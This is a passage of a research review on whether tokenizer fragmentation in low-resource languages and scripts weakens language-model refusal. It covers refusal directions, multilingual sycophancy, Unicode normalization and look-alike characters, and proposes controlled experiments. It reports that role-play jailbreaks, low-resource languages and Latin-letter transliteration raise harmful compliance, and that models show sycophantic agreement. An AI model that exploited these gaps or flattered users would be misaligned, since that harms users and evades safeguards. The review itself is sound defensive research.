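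The choice of layer may explain part of the failure. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, which worked best for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to the English one (cosine similarity −0.01). The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar around layers 20 to 25. Using English's best layer for every language can therefore make a signal seem absent when it is in another layer. Ivanova may also have had few Bashkir examples from which to compute a direction. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful training prompts that a model showed no sign of refusing. If Ivanova did the same, she would have lost most of the harmful Bashkir prompts.

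All three languages use Cyrillic, which tokenizers rarely split into bytes, so byte-level fragmentation probably doesn't explain the high compliance in Bashkir and Tajik.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other. Converting a sentence changes its tokens without changing its language or meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested how similarly Google's Gemma 3 models represent the two versions.

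Karne used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features out of a large set, here 65,536. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each sentence, Karne listed the features active at the last token, then compared two sentences by their overlap:

overlap = features active in both sentences ÷ features active in at least one.

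If one sentence activates features A, B and C and the other B, C and D, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Averaged over 30 sets of everyday sentences and five model sizes, the results were:

| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 |
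| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing a sentence's alphabet altered the features slightly less than rewording it did, even though the tokens differ between alphabets. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in two alphabets had a feature overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. Larger models therefore seem better at representing the same meaning similarly when the tokens differ.

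This is good evidence that a model's representation of a sentence doesn't depend on one particular tokenization, at least in a language that people regularly write in two scripts. It is much weaker evidence about fragmentation, because the two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average. Karne treated this as an advantage because it ruled out token count as an explanation. Within that narrow range, the difference in token count had almost no correlation with overlap (0.055). The gap between English and Amharic or Khmer is far larger than any in the Serbian test.

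The sentences were also harmless, so the test doesn't show whether harm-related features survive a change of alphabet. Less standard spellings may be harder for models. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared requests in their usual written form with the same requests in a second written form. The overlap was only 0.21 to 0.54, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for paraphrases. Models mostly gave off-topic answers, even though they could often recover the meaning when asked.

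### Varying fragmentation alone

None of these studies measures the harmfulness score while varying only how finely a tokenizer splits a request. In the comparisons between languages, training data and translation quality vary along with token counts. The study with the best coverage of rare scripts plots its scores by resource level, so Swahili, which uses the Latin script, is in the same group as Khmer.

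Researchers have already varied the splitting in tests of ordinary accuracy. After Zheng and colleagues did this with English questions, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the idea in 27 languages. The table shows how much accuracy fell, relative to normal splitting:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
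|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Accuracy generally fell further as the pieces got smaller, and it fell more in languages that the tokenizer already fragments more. Finer splitting can therefore reduce accuracy even when the text and the model stay the same. But neither study measured refusal or harmfulness scores. A model that gets more exam questions wrong might still recognise a dangerous request, because that usually takes less precise understanding.

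The same method could test this directly. Researchers could split matched harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi and Swahili into tokens of several sizes, then record the harmfulness score and refusal rate for each size. If fragmentation weakens the harm signal, the gap between the harmful and harmless scores should shrink as the tokens get smaller. If both scores fell together, the model would still represent the harm but be less likely to refuse. If the scores stayed the same and refusals fell anyway, the problem would lie in a later step.

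This test would work less well for the scripts that matter most. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of their main comparison because Qwen's normal tokens for them are already close to single characters. For Khmer or Amharic, a useful test would have to make the tokens larger, and a model needs further training before it can use tokens it has never seen. Researchers would therefore have to train two models that differ only in their tokenizer and give both the same safety training. If the model with larger tokens had higher harmfulness scores for harmful Khmer requests and refused more of them, that would be direct evidence that fragmentation weakens safety.

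## Does token count predict safety failures once training data is taken into account?

Languages that take more tokens tend to have more safety failures, but researchers have rarely checked whether this holds after accounting for training data. Only one study below included token count and training data in the same regression. Training data predicted both outcomes, while token count predicted only one, and neither outcome was refusal. Low-resource languages written in Latin or Cyrillic also do about as badly as those in rare scripts, so fragmentation is probably not the main cause.

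### Why a correlation isn't enough

If scarce text both raises token counts and weakens refusal, it is a confounder, a common cause that can make two things rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. The question mark shows the link in dispute:

```
script and splitting pattern --> more tokens --?--> weaker refusal
                                      ^                   ^
                                      |                   |
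                                      +--- scarce text ---+
```

The table lists four invented languages, each with a training data score from 1 (little text) to 3 (a lot). The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that a model would fail to refuse, first if only training data mattered, then if only token count mattered.

| Language | Data score | Tokens per word | Failures if data is the cause | Failures if tokens are the cause |
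|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 10% | 30% |
| C | 1 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| D | 1 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

A line fitted to token count alone has the same slope in both cases: 10 points more failures per extra token. Adding the data score to the regression separates them. It now fits

failures = a + b × tokens + c × data.

The regression gives b = 0 and c = −20 if data is the cause, and b = 10 and c = 0 if tokens are the cause. It can separate the two causes because A and B have the same amount of data but different token counts, as do C and D.

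Few real languages form such pairs. If r is the correlation between token count and training data, the uncertainty in b grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − r²). At a correlation of −0.8 the factor is 1.67, so 30 languages give about as precise an estimate as 11 would if the two were uncorrelated. Languages also aren't independent. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share a script and many words, so they provide less information than three unrelated languages would.

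Most studies estimate a language's training data from its share of Common Crawl, which is a poor measure because developers filter the web and add other sources. A tokenizer's vocabulary may reflect a developer's actual text better. Token count, which depends on that vocabulary, could then predict failures even in a regression that includes the Common Crawl share, simply because it is the better measure of training data.

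### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The broadest claim that fragmentation weakens safety comes from a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages. They gave each model a user's opinion and two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They then counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the agreeing reply, without having it generate any text.

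The languages fall into three groups: high-resource, low-resource and "zero-shot". The zero-shot languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
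| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

A model choosing at random between the two replies would pick the agreeing one about half the time, so much of the rise could come from guessing. The increase was also nearly the same for harmless and dangerous topics (29.0 and 28.8 points in Mistral), as it would be if the models handled the language worse on every topic. Guessing can't explain everything, because several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the agreeing replies in the paper's examples repeat much of the user's wording, which may make them easier to predict for a model that handles the language poorly.

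The design can't separate the effect of script from the effect of training data, because 12 of the 19 high-resource languages use Latin letters, compared with two of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the five zero-shot ones.

Shah and colleagues used a regression to test whether script and language family predict sycophancy beyond the resource tier. In every model, adding script and family raised R² (the share of the variation between languages that the regression explains), for example from 0.324 to 0.610 in Llama and from 0.672 to 0.875 in Mistral. Rare scripts such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese predicted more sycophancy.

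However, this rise was almost guaranteed. The 38 languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts belong to a single language. The variable for the Khmer script, for example, applies only to Khmer, so the regression can match that language's rate exactly, whatever the reason for it. If every family and script had its own variable, as the paper's formula suggests, the regression had about 26 coefficients for 38 languages. On average, adding that many meaningless variables would explain about 66% of the variation that resource tier leaves unexplained. Family and script explained between 42% and 67% of it, which is no better than chance.

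The regression doesn't include token count. Shah and colleagues plot fertility (tokens per word) against sycophancy separately and describe a strong correlation in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but they give no coefficients in the text. They also count words by the spaces between them, which inflates fertility for Khmer, Lao and Burmese. These three of the five zero-shot languages would therefore look heavily fragmented with almost any tokenizer.

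### Two models that seem to support a causal link

Shah and colleagues claim causal evidence from Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in the low-resource languages, most of which are Indian, than in the high-resource ones, and Gemma 3 was only 0.8 points more sycophantic. Both were much more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. The researchers attribute the small differences in the low-resource languages to tokenizers built to handle Indian scripts efficiently.

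Shah and colleagues cite no source for the claim that Sarvam-M has such a tokenizer. It may instead have kept the tokenizer of a Mistral model, as developers often do when they build on someone else's model. Mistral's Tekken tokenizer handles Hindi far better than Khmer, so the pattern could still fit the fragmentation explanation. But a company that builds a model for Indian languages also trains it on more text in those languages, and elsewhere in the paper Shah and colleagues say that training data coverage is what matters. If Sarvam-M does share a tokenizer with an earlier Mistral model, comparing the two would show how much Sarvam's training achieved with no change in fragmentation.

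Gemma 3's results fit poorly with the claim that fragmentation drives sycophancy. Serval's measurements showed that Gemma 3's tokenizer handles Khmer much better than Llama 3's, so if the claim were right, sycophancy should have increased more in Llama in the zero-shot languages. It increased slightly less, by 11.1 points compared with 13.1 for Gemma. However, Khmer is only one of the five languages, and the models differ in other ways.

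### A score that depends on the tokenizer

The sycophancy score may itself change with fragmentation. A longer reply is less probable simply because it contains more tokens, so Shah and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens in each reply:

score = (sum of log p over all tokens) ÷ (number of tokens).

This works well if a tokenizer splits both replies equally finely, since both averages then shrink by the same factor. It can go wrong if one reply contains more words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose a model gives two replies the same total log-probabilities under two different tokenizers:

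| Reply | Total log₂ p | Tokens, first tokenizer | Score | Tokens, second tokenizer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −24 | 8 | −3.00 | 24 | −1.00 |
| Disagrees | −20 | 10 | −2.00 | 16 | −1.25 |

The reply with the higher score counts as the model's answer, so the model is classed as disagreeing under the first tokenizer and as sycophantic under the second, even though it assigns a higher probability to the disagreeing reply both times. This could push the results in either direction. Dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens would remove the dependence on the tokenizer.

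### The regression that includes both

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, included both token count and data share in one regression. They studied the "Assistant Axis", the direction in a model's activations from playing a character, such as a pirate, to answering as an ordinary AI assistant. They calculated it separately for 31 languages in Qwen3 32B, using translated questions and role-playing instructions.

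They then took two measurements for each of the 30 languages other than English. The first was the cosine similarity between the directions of the language's axis and the English axis, which ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. The second was the axis's length, which shows how far apart the assistant and the characters are. They measured fragmentation in tokens per character rather than per word, because four of the languages don't put spaces between words.

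| | Similarity to English | Length of axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with data share | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Correlation with tokens per character | −0.875 | −0.755 |
| Data share in the joint regression | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | 0.758 (p < 0.001) |
| Tokens per character in the joint regression | −0.429 (p = 0.005) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |

Data share remained a significant predictor of both measurements. Token count remained significant only for similarity to English, where its coefficient was almost as large as that for data share. Yoo and colleagues conclude that fragmentation doesn't fully explain the effect of data. But data share doesn't fully explain the effect of fragmentation on similarity either.

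The remaining token effect might come from how the axis was measured. The measurement averages activations over every token in a reply, so in a fragmented language many of the activations come from the middle of a word, before the model has read all of it. This could change the average without changing how the model behaves. The harmfulness scores described earlier avoid the problem because they use only a prompt's last token.

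A language's axis can also be very different from the English one even if its script isn't rare. Swahili uses Latin letters, yet its axis was the least similar to the English one, even less so than those of Burmese and Malayalam. Chinese was another exception, scoring only 0.621 despite having plenty of data, and its axis was the longest.

The Assistant Axis is related to safety, but only loosely to these results. When the researchers pushed the model towards the assistant end during a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages, the share of clearly harmful answers fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. When they pushed the other way, the share of harmful answers was only 2.1 percentage points higher along a language's own axis than along the English one. Even large differences in direction therefore had little effect on the model's behavior. Yoo and colleagues caution that their correlations don't establish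 a cause, which would take experiments that vary the training data.

### Bytes, Latin letters and translation

Nawal and colleagues measured how often models agree to open a harmful web page. In the first of several checks on the role of script, they compared this rate across seven languages with each language's average number of bytes per character and found almost no correlation (r = −0.16, p = 0.74).

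This is very weak evidence against fragmentation. With only seven languages, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7. Bytes per character also depends on UTF-8 rather than the tokenizer. Most Chinese and Lao characters take three bytes each, but current tokenizers have far more whole tokens for Chinese than for Lao.

They also rewrote the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters and gave them to four closed models. The rate at which the models opened pages rose from 43.4% to 69.7% in Hindi and from 43.9% to 74.4% in Chinese. It should have fallen if the original scripts had been weakening the safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by only 7 percentage points in each language, while the other three models' rates rose by 24 to 57.

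Safeguards can weaken even when a request doesn't use a rare script. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation, because Nawal and colleagues didn't report token counts for the native-script and Latin-letter versions of the requests. Newer tokenizers have many whole-word tokens for Hindi and Chinese in their native scripts but few for the same words in Latin letters, so the Latin-letter requests may have taken more tokens. They were also less familiar to the models, and the Chinese ones were more ambiguous, since many characters share a pronunciation.

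In the third check, they repeated the earlier Igbo translation test for three more languages, giving the closed models English translations of the requests. The original English requests had an admission rate of 39.1%.

| Language | In the original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |

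Translation removed about three quarters of the gap with English in Swahili and two thirds in Igbo, but less than a third in Hindi and none in Chinese. Because translation eliminates both token fragmentation and the unfamiliar language, these results can't show which caused the gap. The two languages that gained most use Latin letters, which suggests that unfamiliarity mattered more.

### Unknown tokens and cut-off replies

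Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked whether tokenization could explain the inconsistent safety labels they found in 12 South Asian languages. They ran 5,000 prompts through the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, found no unknown tokens, and concluded that missing characters were unlikely to be the reason.

None of the ten models tested for safety uses the IndicBERT or XLM-R tokenizer. Those tokenizers averaged 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word on these prompts, whereas Mistral 7B, one of the ten models, takes about five times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. Searching for unknown tokens would also miss fragmentation in most current models, because they encode characters missing from their vocabulary as bytes.

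Another problem with the safety test, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that it limited every reply to 200 tokens. That limit allows much less text in a fragmented language. With GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer, 200 tokens of Odia hold about as much text as 13 English words. Human raters were instructed to label incomplete replies "ambiguous", and in one of the paper's examples, the automated judge gave a Kannada reply that label for the same reason. Odia accounts for five of the ten highest rates of ambiguous replies, including 53.8% for Qwen1.5. Some of those replies may have been labeled ambiguous because the limit cut them off.

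Fragmentation could affect the refusal rates in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which limited replies to 128 tokens. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 128 tokens of Khmer hold about as much content as 12 English words. A model that refuses immediately would still be counted as refusing, but one that restates the request first might be cut off before it refuses. A short limit can also cut off harmful content that would have come later. Fragmentation can therefore change the measured refusal rate even if the model's behaviour doesn't change, and a correlation between token count and refusal would include that error.

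### Low-resource languages in common and rare scripts

A simpler approach is to extend the earlier comparison of Lao and Igbo to other languages that have little data but use different scripts. Averaged over the ten models that Nawal and colleagues tested, the results were:

| Language | Script | Text in mC4 (billions of tokens) | Opened the harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 2,733 | 46.9% |
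| Swahili | Latin | 1.0 | 65.8% |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 0.2 | 77.1% |
| Lao | Lao | 0.1 | 75.2% |
| Igbo | Latin | 0.09 | 74.5% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | – | 70.2% |

Lao and Amharic average 72.7%, and the three low-resource languages written in Latin letters average 72.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened every page in both Lao and Haitian Creole, but fewer than half in Amharic. Its failure in Lao therefore needs an explanation other than the script.

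The refusal rates described earlier from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* suggest the same conclusion, since they differ little between the four rare-script languages (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) and Swahili and Yoruba. Because some models also refuse many harmless requests in these languages, a better measure is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A difference of 100 points would mean that a model distinguishes the two perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't distinguish them at all.

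| Model | Four rare scripts, average | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.9 | 85.2 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 37.8 | 11.0 |

The average for the rare scripts is between Swahili and Yoruba for Gemma and Llama, and above both for Qwen. Gemma does best in the rare scripts, probably because of better multilingual training rather than its large vocabulary, since it is also far ahead in Swahili. Yoruba is an imperfect comparison because it is somewhat fragmented too, but removing it would leave Swahili as the only Latin-script language.

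In Ivanova's test of Qwen2.5 14B, failures vary with the amount of data among languages that share a script. The table's resource classes come from a standard scale that runs from 0 (fewest resources) to 5 (most).

| Language | Script | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | 61.5% |
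| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% |

Ivanova gives no token counts. Bashkir and Tajik may take more tokens than Belarusian, which shares many words with Russian. But a Cyrillic letter has only two bytes, so these languages can't be as fragmented as Khmer is when a tokenizer splits it into bytes.

These comparisons make it unlikely that rare scripts have a large effect. They can't rule out a moderate one of perhaps 10 points, because each comparison involves only a few languages and individual languages differ by more than that.

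### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could vary fragmentation without changing the data by changing only the splitting pattern, as Regmi and colleagues did for Nepali. Khmer would suit this test because the letters-only pattern breaks it up so heavily. Researchers could train a tokenizer with each pattern, then train language models with each tokenizer on two different amounts of Khmer text:

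| | Little Khmer text | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only (more fragmented) | Model A | Model B |
| Letters and marks (less fragmented) | Model C | Model D |

All four models would get the same safety training. A and C would read exactly the same text as each other, as would B and D. The researchers would need to measure the amount of text in bytes, because the same number of tokens would give C and D more text.

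If fragmentation weakens refusal, C should refuse more harmful Khmer requests than A, and D more than B. If only data matters, B should refuse more than A, and D more than C, but changing the pattern should make no difference. A better tokenizer might help only when there is enough text to learn its new tokens, in which case D would refuse more than B, while C and A would refuse equally often.

Swahili and Amharic would be useful controls because the two patterns split them almost identically. If refusal changed in those languages too, the cause would have to be something other than the splitting, such as Khmer words taking up vocabulary entries that other languages had used.

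The test requests should come in matched harmful and harmless pairs, translated by native speakers. Raters should label refusals separately from unusable replies, and the limit on reply length should be in characters. Detecting a rise in refusal from 45% to 55% would take about 390 harmful requests per model. The researchers would also have to train each version several times, because two runs of the same design can differ by chance. Five runs of each version would produce 20 models, fewer than the 54 that Meister and colleagues trained to compare tokenizers.

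## What happens when the same text has more than one encoding?

Two texts can look identical on screen but become different tokens, because Unicode often allows several sequences of code points for the same writing. A standard procedure called normalization removes some of these differences, but many tokenizers don't apply it, and it doesn't cover several variants that people type every day. Some variants make models much less accurate. They might also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the studies below measured accuracy, parsing and translation, not refusal.

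### Composed and decomposed forms

The Korean syllable 한 (*han*) is a block of three letters: h, a and n. Unicode has one code point for the whole block and others for the separate letters:

| Form | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Composed (NFC) | U+D55C | ED 95 9C |
| Decomposed (NFD) | U+1112, U+1161, U+11AB | E1 84 92 E1 85 A1 E1 86 AB |

The composed and decomposed versions of the Korean syllable 한 have no bytes in common, so a token for the composed version can't match any part of the decomposed one. A byte-level tokenizer trained on plenty of ordinary Korean text will probably have a single token for the composed version, but it could split the decomposed version into as many as nine tokens.

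Unicode treats the two sequences as equivalent, and software should display them alike, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025). NFD normalization fully decomposes every character and puts the marks on each letter in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines whatever has a composed form. NFKC also merges characters that are related but not equivalent, such as ⁵ and 5, so it loses information.

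The fixed order matters in scripts that put several marks on one letter. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, found the same Arabic word encoded with the doubling mark before the vowel mark in one professional dataset and after it in another. NFC and NFD both remove this difference. English text in plain ASCII is the same in every form, so a developer who tests only in English won't notice the problem.

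### Which tokenizers normalize

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings of 14 widely used tokenizers. Ten don't normalize text, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and Mistral's Tekken. Qwen3 and Aya convert text to NFC, XGLM to NFKC, and the English-only TokenMonster to NFD. Without normalization, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é".

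*Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that some programs that run open models apply a tokenizer's NFC setting and others ignore it, so decomposed text can take many more tokens in one program than in another, even with the same model.

Normalization improves model performance on ordinary text only slightly. Meister and colleagues trained three pairs of models that differed only in whether the tokenizer applied NFC. Averaged over 31 languages, NFC lowered bits per byte by 0.0019 to 0.0038, and in two of the three pairs the change was larger than the variation between training runs. But the test sentences were probably in NFC already, as most text on the web is, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens when a user types decomposed text.

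*The African Language Tax* suggests that inconsistent normalization could double the token count in scripts with many marks, and sets out to compare NFC and NFD in Ethiopic and Arabic script. Ethiopic should show no difference, because its characters have no decomposed forms.

### Devanagari's dot letters

In Devanagari, a dot below a letter changes its sound. The Hindi word बाढ़ ("flood") ends in such a letter, and Gorman and Pinter found it stored in two ways within a single Hindi dataset:

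| Last letter | Code points in the word | Bytes | Chunks with GPT-2's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code point | U+092C, U+093E, U+095D | 9 | 3 |
| Letter plus dot | U+092C, U+093E, U+0922, U+093C | 12 | 4 |

Papers disagree about whether NFC produces the composed or the decomposed form. Gorman and Pinter write that NFKC, which recombines letters as NFC does, joins the dot to its letter. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (Bhandari and Harit, 2026) also describes NFC as converting Devanagari to composed characters. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) instead says that scripts of this family normalize to decomposed forms.

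Doctor and colleagues are right about most dot letters. Unicode keeps a list of "composition exclusions", characters that normalization splits and never puts back together. The Unicode Consortium gives क़ (U+0958) as an example, and the list covers all eight dot letters from U+0958 to U+095F, including the one in बाढ़. In 2025, a contributor named Martin explained on Unicode's mailing list that experts had preferred the decomposed forms for Devanagari. Three other dot letters, including the Marathi ऱ, stay composed, which may add to the confusion.

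NFC makes बाढ़ longer by splitting ढ़ into a letter and a separate dot. This can also increase fragmentation, because Unicode classes the dot as a mark, and a splitting pattern that matches only letters cuts the word there. Qwen3's tokenizer applies NFC and then such a pattern, so it separates the dot from its letter whichever encoding the user typed.

Consistent encoding still seems worthwhile, even if it adds a code point. When Gorman and Pinter normalized the Hindi dataset before training and testing a grammatical parser, the share of words it analysed correctly rose from 87.09% to 87.38%. This result doesn't depend on how they describe the dot letters, because using either form throughout would have made the spellings match. *MUTANT* (2025), a project on Indian-language tokenizers, also found marginal but consistent gains from NFKC. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian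 Languages* (2025), normalization with script-specific rules changed up to 6% of distinct words and reduced fertility modestly.

### Yoruba letters with no composed form

Yoruba uses dots below letters to mark vowel quality and accents above them to mark tone. Both can change a word's meaning. For example, *ọwọ́* is "hand", *ọwọ̀* is "broom" and *ọ̀wọ̀* is "respect". Unicode has a single code point for ọ but none for ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ or ẹ̀. Even in NFC, ọ́ takes two code points and five bytes, while the similar Vietnamese letter ộ takes one code point and three bytes.

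Túbòsún (2026) explains in *Yorùbà in Unicode* that the difference is an accident of timing. Unicode encoded the Vietnamese letters before it fixed its list of compositions in 2001. It has kept the list stable since then so that normalized text stays normalized in later versions. Túbòsún asks the Unicode Consortium to add the four Yoruba letters, but also explains that this would achieve little, because the new characters would have to be composition exclusions and NFC would split them again.

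Unicode has no single code point for some accented Yoruba letters, such as *ọ̀*, so the accent is encoded as a separate mark. GPT-2's pattern splits words at these marks, a problem that mainly affects abugidas, and cuts *ọ̀wọ̀* into four chunks. This may contribute to Yoruba's high token premium.

Many devices make it hard to type both the dots and the accents. Túbòsún recalls having to choose between them when typing his name in 2001. If a writer leaves out all the marks, the words for "hand", "broom" and "respect" become the same string, *owo*, and no normalization can restore the difference. Some developers remove the marks from all text to make it consistent, but Gorman and Pinter argue against this because it discards information that the model needs.

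### Burmese in Zawgyi

Before Unicode's encoding of Burmese was widely supported, people used fonts with encodings of their own. The best known is Zawgyi, which uses Unicode's Burmese code points but gives some of them different meanings. It also stores some marks in the order in which they appear on screen. This is the word for "Myanmar" in each encoding:

| Encoding | Code points |
|---|---|
| Unicode | U+1019, U+103C, U+1014, U+103A, U+1019, U+102C |
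| Zawgyi | U+103B, U+1019, U+1014, U+1039, U+1019, U+102C |

In Burmese text, U+103B is a mark for a *y* sound in Unicode and for an *r* sound in Zawgyi. The word မြန်မာ ("Myanmar") contains the *r* mark, which Zawgyi stores before the first consonant because the mark starts to the left of that letter. Both versions of the word have six code points and take 18 bytes in UTF-8, so their length doesn't reveal which encoding the writer used. NFC normalization changes neither, because both are valid sequences of Unicode characters. A program has to guess the encoding from patterns in the text before converting the text.

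Htet and Dras (2025) note in *Myanmar XNLI* that these improvised encodings spread widely and that the quality of Burmese text online varies a lot as a result. If a developer doesn't convert the text to a single encoding, the model has to learn two spelling systems from a small amount of data. Burmese would then have less usable training text than its share of web pages suggests.

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) reports text in non-Unicode fonts for several languages besides Burmese, including Ewe, Kashmiri, Meiteilon, Mooré, Navajo and Tamazight. This text usually came from professional translators. A safety researcher who orders test requests in one of these languages could therefore receive text that looks right in the translator's font but reaches the model as nonsense.

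### Look-alike letters in Arabic script

Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Sindhi share most of their letters, but Unicode has separate code points for some that look the same. The Arabic *y* (U+064A) and the Persian one (U+06CC) look alike at the start or in the middle of a word. Doctor and colleagues list six ways to store the Arabic word رئيس (*raʾīs*, "leader"), which differ only between the first letter and the last:

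| Code points in the middle of the word | Appearance | Does NFC correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| U+0626, U+064A | Standard spelling | Already correct |
| U+064A, U+0654, U+064A | Identical | Yes |
| U+0649, U+0654, U+064A | Identical | No |
| U+0626, U+06CC | Identical | No |
| U+06CC, U+0654, U+064A | Extra dots | No |
| U+06CC, U+0654, U+06CC | Extra dots | No |

A general rule can't fix the rest, because the correct letter depends on the language. U+06CC is wrong in Arabic but right in Persian and Urdu. People often use the wrong letter because their keyboard lacks the right one, or because Unicode didn't yet include it when they or their software needed it. Doctor and colleagues wrote separate rules for eight languages, including Urdu and Sindhi, and report statistically significant improvements in translation and language modelling in most of their tests.

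Persian also uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to stop two letters within a word from connecting. Some writers type a space instead or leave the character out.

Altıntaş and colleagues measured the effect of such variants on 14 models with about one billion parameters each, trained identically except for their tokenizers. They asked simple multiple-choice questions in standard Persian, then repeated them as someone with an Arabic keyboard would type them, and again with invisible characters inserted. The table shows how much accuracy fell relative to the standard version:

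| Tokenizer | Normalization | Arabic keyboard | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | NFC | 47% | 38% |
| Aya | NFC | 55% | 23% |
| XGLM | NFKC | 41% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | None | 43% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 53% | 30% |
| ByT5 | None | 39% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 | – | 43% | 24% |

The models answered about 78% of the standard questions correctly, so a relative fall of 43% leaves them at roughly 44%, not far above guessing. The two tokenizers that apply NFC did no better than the others with the Arabic keyboard, as expected, because NFC does not change these letters.

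ByT5 is the most informative case for identifying the cause, because it treats every byte as a token. Persian and Arabic letters both take two bytes in UTF-8, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the number of tokens. Yet ByT5's accuracy fell by 39%, almost as much as the average. Most of the loss in this test therefore seems to come from unfamiliar spelling rather than from splitting the text into more tokens.

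The test has some weaknesses. It started from only 40 questions, and some of them may have been visibly misspelled because an Arabic keyboard lacks four Persian letters, including *p* and *g*. The invisible characters were also in places where a careful writer wouldn't use them. Larger models may not do much better, however. Across all the test's changes to the text, the average loss was 26% for a model with one billion parameters and 22% for one with seven billion.

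### The palochka and other substitutes

Chechen, Avar, Adyghe and other languages of the Caucasus use a letter called the palochka, a vertical stroke that looks like a capital I. Few keyboards have it, so people type similar-looking characters instead. Bapna and colleagues measured how often each version appeared in Chechen web text. They also tested how well their system translated Chechen, Avar and Adyghe into English with some of these versions. They scored the translations with chrF, which is based on how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

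| Character typed | Share of Chechen data | Average chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Latin capital I | 33.6% | – |
| Digit 1 | 30.4% | 49.4 |
| Ukrainian capital І | 4.2% | 49.3 |
| Palochka | 3.8% | 49.6 |
| Latin small l | 2.8% | – |
| Greek capital iota | 0.4% | 49.4 |

The official letter, the palochka, is one of the rarer choices. Normalization doesn't merge the lookalike characters, because Unicode defines them as distinct. The choice of character can also change the tokens. The Chechen word гӀала ("city") is a single run of letters when written with a palochka, but most splitting patterns cut it into three chunks when it is written with a digit 1.

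Even so, the choice barely affected translation. It mattered far more in Akan, Bambara, Dyula and Ewe, West African languages that use the letters ɛ and ɔ. When Bapna and colleagues replaced these letters with similar-looking characters, the average score fell from 33.6 to 25.8. It fell to 25.3 when they used "3" and ")" instead, as people do in text messages.

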